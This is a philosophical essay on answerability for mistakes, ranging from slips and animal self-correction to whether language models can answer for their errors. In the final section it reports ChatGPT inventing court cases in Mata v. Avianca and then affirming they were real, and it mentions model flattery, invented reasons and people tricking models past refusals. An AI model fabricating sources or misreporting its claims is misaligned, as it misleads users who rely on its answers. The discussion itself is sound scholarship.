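O'Brien's main example is an instructor called Sally, who is typing at her computer late at night when a friend asks what she is doing. Sally says that she must make a syllabus before her first class in the morning. On the usual view, this is her reason for typing. O'Brien objects that making the syllabus is not a consideration in favour of typing, because typing is how she makes it. The friend learns from her answer which standards Sally is trying to meet, and this is enough to make criticism possible. If the friend says that a syllabus takes days, Sally can reply that she is reworking an old one.

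The friend might instead ask whether a good night's sleep is more important. Sally could answer, "I'm the instructor." Many people would take this as shorthand for a reason that outweighs sleep, but O'Brien thinks Sally may be refusing to weigh the matter at all. A mother who treated feeding her young child as one option among several would hardly be committed to being its mother, and O'Brien thinks commitments to other roles rule out deliberation in a similar way. She grants that Sally would be giving a reason if she said that turning up without a syllabus would embarrass her. O'Brien therefore concludes only that people can be answerable without giving their reasons, though they sometimes do give them. She leaves open whether practical standards have any real authority over us and, if so, where it comes from.

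### Orange juice in the coffee

Someone who reaches for the milk with her mind on something else might pour orange juice into her coffee. Mylopoulos (2021), in *Oops! I Did it Again*, mentions people pouring it on their cereal. Amaya, in *Out of Habit*, gives the example of someone writing the wrong year on a cheque in early January.

Slips, like the absent-minded walk to the salad bar, are performance mistakes. Amaya defines them in *The Argument from Slips* as actions contrary to a governing intention. The person is able to do what she intended and, unlike someone with a compulsion or a tic, does not have to resist an urge. Once she notices the slip, she can usually correct it just by trying again.

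Some philosophers have treated slips as malfunctions. Amaya reports that Hilary Putnam compared slips of the tongue to accidents in a machine's printing device, and that Daniel Dennett called slips "either malfunctions or outcomes of misdesign". If they are right, the bookkeeper's dropped digit is a malfunction, like the calculator's error from a worn contact, and the client has nothing to ask her about it.

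Amaya disagrees, partly because slips are often nearly right. A driver who has just moved house and is thinking of other things goes to her own old address, not her uncle's. When people say a wrong word, it is almost always of the same grammatical type as the right one, and typically related in meaning. He argues that people cannot bring everything they know to mind at once, so habits and familiar associations fill the gaps. This usually works well, but occasionally gives the wrong result when circumstances have changed. He compares this process to the rules of thumb that seemed to lead to the misjudgements of probability that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied.

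This shows that people can slip even when nothing in them has broken down. It does not by itself show that slips are mistakes someone can answer for, since Haugeland's bird was also working properly when it rejected the harmless butterfly. The person with the coffee differs from the bird because she was trying to add milk and can see for herself that she failed.

Smith's view has trouble with the person who pours juice into her coffee by mistake. She never judged that juice belongs in coffee, so she has no judgement to defend. Smith could treat the slip like the forgotten birthday and say that it shows how little the coffee matters to her. But people also make slips with things that matter a great deal to them, and Amaya objects to crediting someone with a hidden attitude when the slip is the only evidence for it. Shoemaker's categories do not help, because putting juice in one's own coffee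 need not show anything about one's character, judgement or regard for others. He can reply that his subject is moral responsibility, but Smith cannot easily set the case aside, because she extends answerability to non-moral matters. Someone who tells the person "That's the juice!" is criticising what she did, and she would accept the criticism.

O'Brien's view handles the slip best. The person set a standard for what she poured when she decided to have milk in her coffee. We can criticise her by that standard even though she had no reason to pour juice. O'Brien does not discuss slips by name, and her principle concerns intentional actions, while nobody would normally call pouring the juice intentional. But making the coffee was intentional, and she holds that people are answerable for how they perform an intentional action as well as for performing it. One of her examples, a man who says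 he is taking the number 78 bus to town and then begins to board the 550, could easily be a slip.

We still need something like Smith's view to assess the conduct around a slip. The standard for adding explains what was wrong with dropping the digit, but whether the bookkeeper should have checked the total before sending the bill depends on how much money was at stake, how often she slips and what else she had to do that day. She can cite all of these as reasons for not checking, and if her reasons are poor, the client can more easily blame her for not checking than for dropping the digit.

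On O'Brien's account, an answerable agent must be able to recognise the standards and act on them. This distinguishes the bookkeeper from the calculator, although both can fail to carry. The person pouring juice stops when someone points out the mistake, but pointing out a worn contact in a calculator doesn't repair it.

### What criticism can change

Suppose the bookkeeper rounds each item on a bill to the nearest whole number before adding, so three items at 1.40 each come to 3 instead of 4.20. The client could prevent this by installing software that refuses rounded entries, or he could show her the three items and the two totals. If she sees why the rounded total is wrong, she can look for the same fault in old bills, and she may also stop rounding the hours on timesheets. The software limits what she can enter, but the example changes her judgement about rounding, which she can apply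 to cases he has not thought of.

The person criticized can also correct the critic. The bookkeeper may point out that this customer's contract requires rounding item by item, and the client then has to withdraw his objection. If rounding every item was the client's own rule and he complains that she ignored it, she can use the same three items to argue that the rule should change. A calculator's failure may lead an engineer to revise its specification, but the engineer has to work out what was wrong with the specification.

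A mistake can also help people decide what not to change. Morales Carbonell, in *Mistakes as revealing and as manifestations of competence*, develops the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea that a person must have beliefs about a subject to make a mistake about it. If someone's failed proof is partly right, for example, it may show that her general grasp of mathematics is sound, so she should not abandon all of it. Morales Carbonell separates policies for avoiding or detecting errors from policies for dealing with them once found. He also discusses Michael Rescorla's view that the rules of assertion govern how we must react to a challenge and do not restrict what we may assert. On that view, the bookkeeper broke no rule of assertion by entering 115, but she would break one by ignoring the client's question.

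Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, make a similar contrast between human subordinates and AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals through many steps with limited supervision. A manager can ask a subordinate "do you see why this matters" and correct a misunderstanding in conversation. They say this can't be done reliably with an AI agent, because a conversation isn't guaranteed to change its underlying dispositions. They therefore recommend that people state the relevant plans and values explicitly before the system acts, and afterwards inspect what it did.

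Criticism is less effective against slips, even in people. The bookkeeper who drops a digit doesn't have a false belief about addition that criticism could change. She will correct this total if the client points out the error, but a printed record of her sums or a colleague who rechecks them will probably do more to prevent the next slip. To choose between such remedies, the client needs to ask what causes her slips, as an engineer would.

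### Whether criticism is only another cause

A sceptic might say that criticism is just another kind of repair, because the client makes sounds that affect the bookkeeper's brain and she then makes fewer errors.

A client who criticises his bookkeeper usually hopes the criticism will have good effects, but it can also be judged by whether it is correct. Suppose the bookkeeper correctly writes a total of 125, and the client, who has added wrongly, persuades her to change it to 115. He has changed her behaviour as he intended, but his criticism was wrong and he owes her a retraction. If he instead rightly objects to a total of 115 and she refuses to listen, his criticism is correct even though it has no effect.

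The sceptic might answer that the client did not *improve* her behaviour by getting her to write 115. That is true, but false criticism can also improve what people do. A teacher might find that a pupil works harder if she tells him that his correct answers are wrong. If criticism were only a way to get better work, she would have nothing to apologise for, but the pupil could complain that his answers had been right.

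People sometimes blame others without trying to improve their behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that private blame is more familiar than private praise. A client who silently blames a bookkeeper after she has retired cannot be trying to improve her adding. People may tend to blame because blame usually improves behaviour, but that would not tell us whether this bookkeeper deserves it.

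A stronger sceptical reply is that a program could also check each proposed correction and reject the false ones, so people are not alone in responding to whether a correction is right. Criticising such a program would still differ from repairing a worn electrical contact, because only the program's response would depend on whether the correction was true. But the example suggests that criticism may apply to some machines as well as to people.

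Strawson considered a related view, that blame and punishment are justified because they are useful for regulating behaviour. He did not deny that they are useful, but he thought the view left out what these practices are, because they "do not merely exploit our natures, they express them". He added that we need to remember this to understand how they have their effects. If the bookkeeper learned that the client expressed disappointment only because it lowered her error rate, she would have less reason to take it as a judgement of her work, and it might well stop working.

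## Does error matter only for those who can answer for it?

The client can argue with his bookkeeper, but an engineer can only repair a calculator. The opening section set out three theses about systems that can answer for what they do. The blame thesis says that we can properly blame only such systems. The debt thesis says that only they owe reasons, corrections or amends. The existence thesis says that nothing would count as an error without answerable beings.

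### Blaming a chimpanzee

When we blame people, we usually want them to explain themselves, and if the explanation is good, we withdraw the blame. A calculator could never show us that we had blamed it unfairly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026), medieval European courts nonetheless tried and punished farm animals, dogs, rodents and insects. Some scholars think these trials were meant more for the human audience than for the animals.

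The same entry describes a harder case. Duane, a wild chimpanzee and former alpha male, wanted a female called Lola to leave the group with him. She misunderstood and offered to mate on the spot. After several more attempts he beat her and threw her out of a tree, and she died of her injuries. If a man did this in a rage, he could hardly excuse himself by saying that his emotions had overcome him. Chimpanzees can also restrain their impulses and foresee many of the effects of their actions.

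Some philosophers therefore apply Strawson's idea that resentment responds to ill will. They argue that an agent can show good or ill will without thinking about morality, as when someone helps a friend simply to make her day easier. Duane's indifference to Lola's welfare would then be ill will, and resentment would be fitting. Mark Rowlands takes a middle position, arguing that animals can act from morally good or bad motives but do not deserve praise or blame for doing so.

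This is partly a disagreement about what blame is. We can judge that a foreign government mistreats its citizens even if we can't call it to account, and we can judge Duane's conduct in a similar way. If blame is only a judgement like this, the blame thesis is probably false. If blame includes a demand for a reply, as R. Jay Wallace held, the thesis is hard to deny, because the demand would mean nothing to Duane and it would be unfair to punish him for not meeting it. Martha Nussbaum holds that trained dogs are to some extent accountable for biting a child, since they can reliably follow rules of good behaviour. But a scolding can teach a dog not to bite without giving it a chance to defend its conduct, so scolding is more like training than like the client's complaint.

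### An argument about debts

The bookkeeper who misread an invoice owes her client a correction even if nobody blames her. The calculator seems to owe nothing, and one can argue for the debt thesis as follows:

1. If a system owes a reply, a correction or amends, someone could address an "ought" to it, such as "You ought to put this right."
2. We can sensibly address an "ought" only to something that can take it as a reason for acting.
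3. If something can take an "ought" as a reason, we can sensibly ask it for its reasons.
4. So a system owes something after an error only if we can sensibly ask it for its reasons.

The first premise is not true of every "ought". *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted* notes that a sheet of A4 paper ought to measure 210 by 297 millimetres and that a watch ought to keep the time. Nobody would tell the watch that it ought to, however. The article separates norms for artefacts from norms for human agents. Debts belong with the second group, and they also involve a creditor. In *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, the philosopher Michael Thompson calls the normativity of justice "bipolar" because it always relates two parties. If the bookkeeper wrongs her client, that same fact makes him someone she has wronged. If she owes him a correction, he can claim it, and he has to claim it from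 somebody, so the premise seems to hold for debts.

How demanding the second premise is depends on what it takes to treat something as a reason. Korsgaard thinks that an agent must be able to step back from her motives and ask whether she should act on them. Rowlands, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds similar reasoning in Aristotelian and Kantian writers. On this reasoning, an agent that cannot examine its motives cannot control them, and it makes no sense to say that it should embrace or resist a motive if it can do neither. Rowlands replies that an agent's thoughts about its motives are further mental states, so we can ask again what gives it control over those. His reply counts against Korsgaard's demanding reading, but the premise requires only that the system grasp the "ought" and that grasping it could affect what the system does, a test that a calculator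 still fails.

The argument concerns only what the debtor itself must do, so the taxation of babies is only an apparent counterexample. A baby who inherits a house may owe tax on it, although no baby can take a tax demand as a reason. But a guardian has to pay the bill out of the baby's money, so the tax office still addresses its demand to someone who can act on it.

The third premise is the weakest. Some creatures seem able to act on a standard, and even use it to correct themselves, although they could not answer if asked why.

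### Creatures that correct themselves

In *Metacognition, Agency, and Errors*, the philosopher Kristin Andrews describes an account of agency that she was developing with Santiago Amaya. Philosophers usually require an autonomous agent to be able to think about her own reasons. Andrews and Amaya worry that even adult humans rarely meet this requirement. They propose that an agent is an organism "capable of grasping norms and modifying its behavior" to fit them. To find such organisms, they look for animals that correct their own mistakes without anyone pointing them out.

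Andrews collected examples from people who work with animals. An orangutan called Siti was about to bite into a rattan stem four leaves from the tip, when the right place was three. She paused with her mouth open, looked at the tip, moved up one leaf and bit there. Orangutans at Toronto Zoo sometimes wince after getting an easy task wrong, then quickly try to correct the mistake.

Other examples are less clear. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz had a goose that walked to a mirror every evening before going upstairs to bed. One night he let it in very late, and it ran straight upstairs, paused, came back down to the mirror and went up again. It may have noticed that it had left something out, or it may only have been uneasy until it completed its routine. Experiments are also hard to interpret. Some animals decline a memory test when they cannot remember the answer, but Peter Carruthers has suggested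 that they may merely feel undecided. One reader of Andrews's piece also warned that people's sense of norms is adapted to dealing with other people, so it may respond to whatever looks human in an animal.

Researchers disagree about how widespread such self-correction is. Jonathan Birch traces human norms to skilled toolmaking, in which the maker compares her work with an internal model of how it should turn out. Andrews and Westra (2021) suggest in *If Skill is Normative, Then Norms are Everywhere* that norms of skill extend across the great apes and even to honeybees. Birch doubts in his reply, *Refining the Skill Hypothesis*, that apes need such a model to dip for ants, though he agrees that people can make errors "by the agent's own lights" in actions as basic as grasping a cup.

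An animal may also hold someone else to a standard. When a dolphin called Circe responded wrongly to a signal, her trainer, the biologist Diana Reiss, gave her a time-out by stepping back from the tank and ignoring her for a while. Circe disliked the spiny tails of the fish she was fed, so Reiss cut them off. Once, when Reiss forgot, Circe spat out the fish, swam to the far side of the pool and hung upright in the water, looking at her. Reiss later gave her untrimmed fish on purpose and got the same response every time. If Circe was giving Reiss a time-out, as Reiss thought, she objected to an error, although she could not say what it was or, unlike the bookkeeper's client, listen to an excuse.

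Young children are also in between. The philosopher Kristina Musholt objected to Andrews that people can usually say why they crossed the street or went to the kitchen, and that when they can't, we may doubt whether they were in control of their actions. Andrews answered that if children are not very good at giving reasons until middle childhood, something still distinguishes younger children from rocks. She thinks children typically have a basic kind of agency before they become autonomous agents, and she wants to understand that earlier stage.

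Suppose a two-year-old knocks over her brother's tower, sees him crying and starts to put the bricks back. Her parents may ask her why she did it, partly to teach her how such questions work, but they do not expect much of an answer. But she has treated the fallen tower as a reason to act, which contradicts the third premise. One could save the premise in her case by saying that we can ask her for reasons because she will learn to give them, but this would not help with Siti, who will never learn to give them.

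The debt thesis therefore needs to be split into a claim about owing reasons and a claim about owing correction. A creature that cannot give reasons does not owe them, because it could not understand a request for them. Correcting an error requires only that the creature recognise it and be able to put it right. The two-year-old may therefore owe her brother a new tower before she is old enough to owe him an explanation. Siti owes nobody either one, but this is because where she bites her rattan concerns only her.

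### The defective toaster

A defender of answerability could accept all this and still maintain that errors which create no debts have no normative weight. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave a reason to disagree in her 2008 book *Normativity*. She called some kinds of thing "goodness-fixing". Atiq (2023) explains that what it is to belong to such a kind sets a standard for judging its members better or worse. Thomson's examples, which Davis (2016) repeats, include toasters, burglars and tennis players. Anyone who knows what a toaster is can tell that one which leaves the bread cold is defective, but knowing what a pebble is does not tell us what a defective pebble would be.

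Burelli (2019), in *Norms from Nature. Etiological Functions as Normative Standards*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering functions. If a knife is for cutting, we can judge knives by how well they cut, and this standard doesn't depend on morality. A blunt knife malfunctions, but its function is still to cut, so it falls short of the standard.

Thomson's burglar is bad at burglary if he wakes the whole household, but this gives nobody a reason to want him to do better. *Robust vs Formal Normativity II* (Howard and Laskowski 2023) discusses a relevant distinction. Moving a pawn three spaces and driving drunk both break rules, but only the drunk driver has done something serious. Some philosophers say that only the reasons against drunk driving are "robustly" normative. They could treat a toaster's defect like the pawn's move and object that it is a matter of classification, with no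 authority over anyone.

Howard and Laskowski themselves doubt that the notion of specially authoritative normativity is useful enough to keep. Even if we keep it, the toaster still counts as defective. The objection shows that evaluating something differs from telling someone what to do, and Thomson's reply is compatible with that. The toaster's owner can truthfully call it a bad toaster and return it to the shop for that reason, although what the shop then owes her depends on the terms of the sale.

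Evaluating the toaster also differs from explaining what went wrong. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, disputes the view, which he attributes to Peter Kroes, that explaining how a device's structure enables it to fulfil its function is normative. If De Ridder is right, an engineer can explain in purely physical terms why the toaster stays cold. Calling it defective adds that it ought to get hot.

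### What is bad for an organism

Unlike a broken toaster, a sick animal may be worse off for its condition. The French philosopher of medicine Georges Canguilhem made this difference central to his 1943 doctoral thesis. He argued that measurements of a body can show only that it varies from others. We call a state pathological because it is bad from the point of view of whoever is in it, and doctors aim at health because patients value it.

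*Two Kinds of Biological Normativity* (Veit, 2023) emphasises that Canguilhem did not restrict this point of view to conscious beings. He took a living body's reaction to a wound or an infection to show that "life is not indifferent to the conditions in which it is possible". He also thought that organisms establish their own norms. A patient who can no longer do everything he used to may settle into a new way of living in a narrower environment, and is ill to the extent that his possibilities have narrowed.

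Veit takes an example from Heather Browning, a philosopher who has worked as a zookeeper. She looked after a lemur that had lost an arm in an accident but moved about happily on its other three limbs and did almost everything other lemurs do. On Veit's reading, Canguilhem would not call this lemur's state pathological. John Matthewson and Paul Griffiths would still say that something has gone wrong with it, because they judge organisms by what selection favoured and by their fitness.

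Matthewson and Griffiths describe four ways things can go wrong for an organism, whatever anyone thinks about it. Mice with a mutation that disables their receptors for leptin, a hormone that controls hunger, tend to become obese. Glow-worms have a working mechanism for finding mates, but artificial light makes it hard to use. A monkey flower in poor soil flowers early and produces few seeds, which is the best it can do there. People born in a cold climate tend to have fewer sweat glands as adults, which puts them at a disadvantage if they move somewhere hot.

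Only the mice have a broken mechanism. The people's bodies made what Matthewson and Griffiths call a "good bet" on the climate, and it turned out badly. But Matthewson and Griffiths's standards do not always identify what is bad for the individual. A glow-worm that never finds a mate has lower fitness, but it need not suffer or die sooner. Canguilhem's standard is closer to the second sense of normative weight, on which an error matters because it is bad for the system that makes it. Veit thinks both standards are real and neither reduces to the other.

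Someone might object that nothing can be good or bad for a flower, because a flower feels nothing. If so, errors matter in this sense only for creatures with feelings. That would exclude flowers, and perhaps glow-worms, but still include mice, babies and many other creatures that cannot give reasons. The boundary would depend on feeling rather than answerability.

Mark Bickhard argues that an organism must sometimes be able to detect its own errors, since otherwise it could not learn from them. In his view, many theories of representation allow only an outside observer to discover an error, because only the observer can compare the animal's signal with what is really there. He proposes that an animal represents its surroundings by anticipating what will happen if it acts. A frog that flicks its tongue at a pebble anticipates food. When none arrives, the anticipation fails, and the failure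 can change what the frog does next. By this test, Haugeland's bird that eats the poisonous orange butterfly may discover its error by falling ill, but his bird that refuses the harmless yellow butterfly will never find out.

Detecting an error is not enough to make it matter to the system that detects it. Lift doors that open again when they hit a suitcase register that something has gone wrong. But unlike a lift, a frog has to eat, and it will starve if it keeps catching pebbles instead of insects.

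### Whether all norms are social

All these replies assume that there are standards that hearts and frogs can fail to meet. According to the existence thesis, there would be no such standards without answerable beings. The best support for this thesis comes from a problem about rules that Toribio traces to Wittgenstein. If following a rule always meant interpreting a statement of it, we would need another rule to interpret that statement, then another to interpret that rule, and so on. At some point people must act in a certain way without interpreting anything. We then have to explain what makes that way right and not merely usual.

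One popular answer is that standards of correctness come from other people. The bookkeeper's teachers corrected her when she forgot to carry, and she learnt to correct herself and others. Someone who had always lived alone could not rely on such corrections, and it is hard to see how she could distinguish following a rule from merely thinking she was following it. Brandom argues that people institute the norms governing claims and concepts by keeping score on one another. On a more sweeping version of this view, people institute every standard of correctness by holding one another to account. Kennelly (2022), writing on Kant and Korsgaard, similarly suggests that to say something is constrained by norms is fundamentally to include it in our evaluative practices.

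The naturalist replies that animals had hearts for hundreds of millions of years before people existed, and that some of those hearts malfunctioned on either account of biological function. Christensen and Bickhard think that a norm must have existed even before natural selection acted, because selection can favour a new trait only if it is already useful to the organism that has it, and calling something useful means calling it good in some way.

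A defender of the social view might answer that our standards also apply to the past. Mountains were thousands of metres high before anybody defined the metre, and an ancient heart can likewise have failed by a standard that people introduced much later. But the mountain already had its height, and the metre only lets us state it. If "failed" also describes something that was already so, such as an animal's dying from lack of circulating blood, that is enough for the naturalist's case.

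The defender could then say that the animal had a need but that there was no norm, since nothing in nature makes it true that an animal ought to live. Davies would agree, because he denies that hearts are supposed to do anything. This position is consistent, but it rests on a general doubt about norms in nature, not on the fact that nobody was there to hold anyone to account.

Social norms may not require people who can answer for themselves, either. The philosopher Evan Westra and his colleagues, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, define a social norm as a pattern that members of a group conform to because other members reward conformity or punish deviation. Cleaner wrasse, small fish that eat parasites off larger ones, would rather eat the larger fish's mucus, but when a female does so, a male chases her away. The wrasse have a norm by this definition, and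 so do swarming Mormon crickets, which eat any cricket that stops marching. Westra and his colleagues accept that the crickets have a norm.

Many people will feel that a cricket that stops has been unlucky and has done nothing wrong. To explain why, they must say that a norm requires more than enforcement. They could add that the punished party must be able to recognise its error, or to complain if the punishment was undeserved. But a punishment is undeserved only by some standard. If people create every standard by correcting one another, we have to ask what makes those corrections right, and appealing to further corrections raises the same question.

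### When everyone is wrong

According to Toribio, Haugeland made a different objection to social accounts of truth-telling. He thought they leave no room for the distinction between what a community finds proper to say and what is objectively correct.

People in central and eastern Europe used to eat the brown roll-rim, a mushroom many of them thought was safe when cooked. It can provoke an immune reaction that destroys red blood cells, sometimes after years of apparently harmless meals. The German mycologist Julius Schäffer died after eating it in 1944. If a statement is correct whenever the community accepts it, then a village where everyone called the mushroom harmless and corrected any child who said otherwise would have been right for as long as the villagers believed it.

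Defenders of the social view can answer that people set the standard but do not decide what meets it. The villagers settled that "poisonous" applies to whatever makes people ill when they eat it, and the roll-rim does that, so it was poisonous whatever they believed. This explains their mistake, but only if they had settled on that meaning. Kripke's sceptic would say that their word might have meant "makes people ill and is not a roll-rim". Everything they had ever said, and every correction they had ever made, would fit this meaning just as well, and under it they were not mistaken.

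Brandom can give a better answer, because he does not make the community the judge. Each of his scorekeepers compares other people's commitments with what that scorekeeper takes to be true, so a visiting doctor can say that the whole village is wrong, and the villagers can say the same about the doctor. Nobody here treats "everyone here accepts it" as meaning "it is true", which shows that people who hold one another to account already distinguish between the two. But this does not explain what made the villagers wrong before the doctor arrived, when none of them had any doubts.

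Naturalists can say that the mushroom made the villagers wrong, but they still have to explain how the villagers' word came to be about poison. Papineau (1999) argues that the norms of judgement are not a special problem for naturalists, contrary to an assumption he finds in Brandom, McDowell and others. He accepts that there are true statements about how we ought to judge, and he argues that naturalists can accommodate them as easily as anyone else.

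The social view is most convincing about standards that people could have set differently. If chess players everywhere agreed to let pawns move three spaces, the move would become correct. The villagers could have agreed to call roll-rims "harmless", but the mushrooms would still have made people ill.

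## Can a language model answer for its errors?

Suppose someone asks a language model whether the brown roll-rim is safe to eat, and it replies that the mushroom is safe if cooked. She objects that the species killed Julius Schäffer. The model responds with an apology, a retraction and an explanation that older books listed the species as edible. A person who said all this would have answered for her mistake. Whether the model has done so depends on what answering requires besides suitable words.

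The bookkeeper's replies to her client suggest some requirements for answering for an error. Her reply depended on whether his objection was right, so she would have answered a bad objection differently. The reasons she gave were supposed to be ones she had relied on, or at least ones she was now prepared to rely on. Once she had withdrawn the figure of 115, she was obliged not to send it out again. She also owed him the reply.

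Models sometimes fail the first requirement badly. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) recounts the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it said they were, again without any basis in the law reports.

Retractions are also short-lived. A conversation normally leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so it may tell someone else tomorrow that cooked roll-rims are safe, unless its developers retrain it or the product stores a note. A bookkeeper who forgot every correction overnight could still give good reasons during the day, but her clients would need another way to make the corrections last.

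Better systems might overcome these failings. Some writers argue that even then a model's replies would not be answers.

### Squawks and assertions

Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot assert anything because they cannot be responsible for what they do. On Brandom's account, to assert something is to make oneself responsible for defending it. Most people who write about the ethics of AI already accept that machines are not morally responsible, but Sparrow and Flenady think these writers have overlooked this consequence.

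Their own reason for denying that machines are responsible concerns bodies. We look at a wrongdoer's face and listen to her tone of voice to tell whether she feels remorse or is only irritated by the consequences. They ask what it would mean to say that something like a filing cabinet felt remorse. But the argument about assertion is also meant for people who reject this reason and deny machines responsibility for some other reason.

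Sparrow and Flenady compare the outputs of AI systems to the squawks of Brandom's parrot, which at most labels red things, as a measuring instrument does, and cannot infer anything from the label. They acknowledge that ChatGPT, at the time of writing, could sometimes produce the right inferences, so they add that understanding must also show in action. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run. The child does not understand what she has said. Sparrow and Flenady say that ChatGPT, likewise, cannot stop when a light turns red.

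This addition is less convincing now that developers connect language models to software that lets them carry out tasks, and driverless cars stop at red lights. If a system drew the right inferences and acted on them, Sparrow and Flenady could still say that nobody could hold it responsible for failing to stop. But their argument would then rest entirely on the denial of responsibility, and the comparison to a parrot would add little.

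The step from responsibility to assertion is doubtful too, because the responsibility that Brandom describes need not be moral. A four-year-old who reports that the dog has been sick in the kitchen has little moral responsibility. Her parents can still ask how she knows, and she can say that she saw it, or take it back if the mess turns out to be spilled porridge. She seems to have made an assertion. Sparrow and Flenady might reply that her parents are already bringing her up as a moral agent. Even so, her report seems to be an assertion now because she can respond to their questions. The fact that most people would not blame a machine does not show that it cannot do the same.

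Sparrow and Flenady also claim that what machines "assert" does not by itself give us any reason to believe or do anything. They write that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" if no person vouches for it. But they agree with Brandom that the parrot's squawk is good evidence of something red. They also allow that someone might observe a machine over time, conclude that its outputs track something, and form beliefs on that basis.

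These claims are hard to reconcile. Suppose a hiker spends two weeks in an abandoned hut with a barometer, and it rains every time the needle drops. By the end, a falling needle gives her a reason to pack a raincoat, although nobody has vouched for the barometer. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that she now vouches for it herself, but the correlation supports her belief whether or not she would defend the barometer to anyone. They may mean only that an output gives no reason to someone who has no idea how it relates to the world. That is true, but it is equally true of footprints and tree rings, which are good evidence without being anyone's testimony.

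A language model's output can be evidence without being testimony, so a reader who relies on it is trusting the model's track record rather than a speaker's word. That record varies by subject. A model that is nearly always right about chemistry may still make up people's birthdays, so the reader needs to know how accurate it is on the kind of question she is asking.

### A position in a practice

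Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, looks for the answer in the practice of communication instead of in the machine. He borrows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's idea that communication is complete when a receiver interprets an utterance, whatever went on inside the sender. Models can therefore take part in communication, but only people decide whether an output is correct and have to account for relying on it. An output that nobody takes up has no standing. On this view, we can call the reply about the roll-rim wrong, but the model has not made a mistake, because it never committed itself to anything.

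Fenoglio uses "committing oneself" to mean occupying a position in which others can challenge one's claims, impose sanctions and withdraw entitlements, with consequences that one has to bear. He says that no behaviour can prove that a system has such a position, and that he intends this result. Similarly, a person is not a judge until somebody appoints her, even if she knows the law perfectly and decides imaginary cases very wisely.

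The comparison also raises a difficulty, because governments appoint judges partly for what they have shown they can do. If people could give anything they liked a position in the practice of asserting, they could give one to a calculator, and a calculator would lack one only because they had decided not to give it one. If calculators are unsuitable, what a candidate can do must matter. A model's behaviour would then be relevant to whether we should give it this position, even if it could not confer the position automatically. Fenoglio's view allows for this, since he rules out only that a machine could become a participant "from its own side" and does not say whether future institutions could make artificial systems participants.

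A practice can also exclude people who are able to answer. In 1854 the Supreme Court of California ruled that Chinese witnesses could not testify against white people. The witnesses lost their standing in court, but they understood the questions as well as before, which is part of why the ruling wronged them. So a speaker's lack of standing does not show that asking for its reasons would be unfitting. Fenoglio gives good grounds for saying that models lack this standing now, but we need a separate argument to show that they don't deserve it.

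Researchers have found that conventions can emerge among models that interact with one another, but Fenoglio thinks these are only stable patterns until people adopt them as norms. Westra and his colleagues, who accept that marching crickets have a norm, would look instead at whether the models reward conformity or punish deviation. This disagreement is about what a norm is, and it would remain however sophisticated the models became.

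### How developers train a model and how it runs

Sarma's argument about how developers build language models is that a system governed by norms must be able to treat some boundaries as ones it can't trade off against other goals, and to stop when it is about to cross one. Sarma imagines an aircraft flying through a storm while its instruments contradict each other. The autopilot keeps computing the best course from readings that are now meaningless, whereas a human pilot stops what she is doing because continuing would be impermissible.

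According to Sarma, language models can do neither of these things because of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict the rankings by giving each output a single number, the reward. They then adjust the language model's parameters to increase its expected reward. Accuracy, politeness and safety all contribute to the same number, so a large enough gain in one can make up for a loss in another. If accuracy contributes 100 points, the system will sacrifice it for 101 points of user satisfaction. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests only adds another quantity to the sum, and Sarma thinks that people who trick a model into complying have made compliance score higher than refusal.

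This is broadly right as an account of training, but Sarma says that the phases of training are also "architectural commitments", and that the running system still selects its outputs by maximising reward. When a language model runs, it uses its parameters and the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a simple procedure then picks one. The model does not ordinarily calculate a reward. Even if the procedure always picks the most probable piece, it is not comparing how pleased the user would be, just as a dog bred to retrieve birds is not working out what its breeder prefers when it runs after one.

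Sarma draws much the same distinction for people. Natural selection also favoured one thing, reproductive success, but Sarma argues that this does not prevent human beings from being governed by norms. Selection produced mechanisms with their own ways of working, which do not track fitness from moment to moment, and some of them let us override our impulses. Training may also produce mechanisms of this kind. Knowing the training method is not enough, however, to tell whether a particular model has a mechanism that treats some considerations as decisive.

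Sarma could fall back on the point that a running model, whatever it represents internally, ends by giving each option a score. Sarma thinks this leaves nothing that could stop the process at a boundary. But a final score does not show that every consideration could be traded off against the others. Suppose a program scores possible answers from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and subtracts 2 from any answer that recommends a poisonous mushroom. The best forbidden answer scores −1 and the worst permitted one scores 0, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for the poison. Sarma would say that this program only avoids low scores and does not recognise that poisoning people is wrong. That may be true, but then the program's fault is that it fails to recognise this wrong, and we still need to know why optimisation must always produce such a failure.

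In practice a language model's boundaries are less firm than this program's, since the usual formula gives every next piece of text at least a tiny probability. But people also give up their firmest principles under enough pressure. Sarma replies that a person who gives way still has the ability to stop and has failed to use it, whereas the model never had it. Sarma concedes that outside observers cannot establish that this ability is present, but thinks a model's flattery and invented reasons can show it is absent. People flatter too, and Haidt argued that they often make up their reasons afterwards. If these failures show only that a person did not use the ability, they cannot show that a model lacks it.

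### Rescue dogs, companies and credit scores

Philosophers who credit machines with more disagree about what they deserve credit for. In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued that artificial agents can be accountable without being responsible, and compared them to search-and-rescue dogs. A dog that finds a missing person is the source of something good, although the dog treats the search as a game. Similarly, a program can be the source of something bad, and people can modify, disconnect or delete it without first settling whether it has a mind.

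This is a weaker kind of accountability than the bookkeeper's, because it does not involve asking for reasons. It is more like judging what Duane did to Lola without expecting him to defend himself. Floridi and Sanders help explain why we might want to trace a harm to a program even when no person is clearly at fault. But we can also trace a harm to a calculator and throw it away, so their view gives no reason to think a model's apology is an answer.

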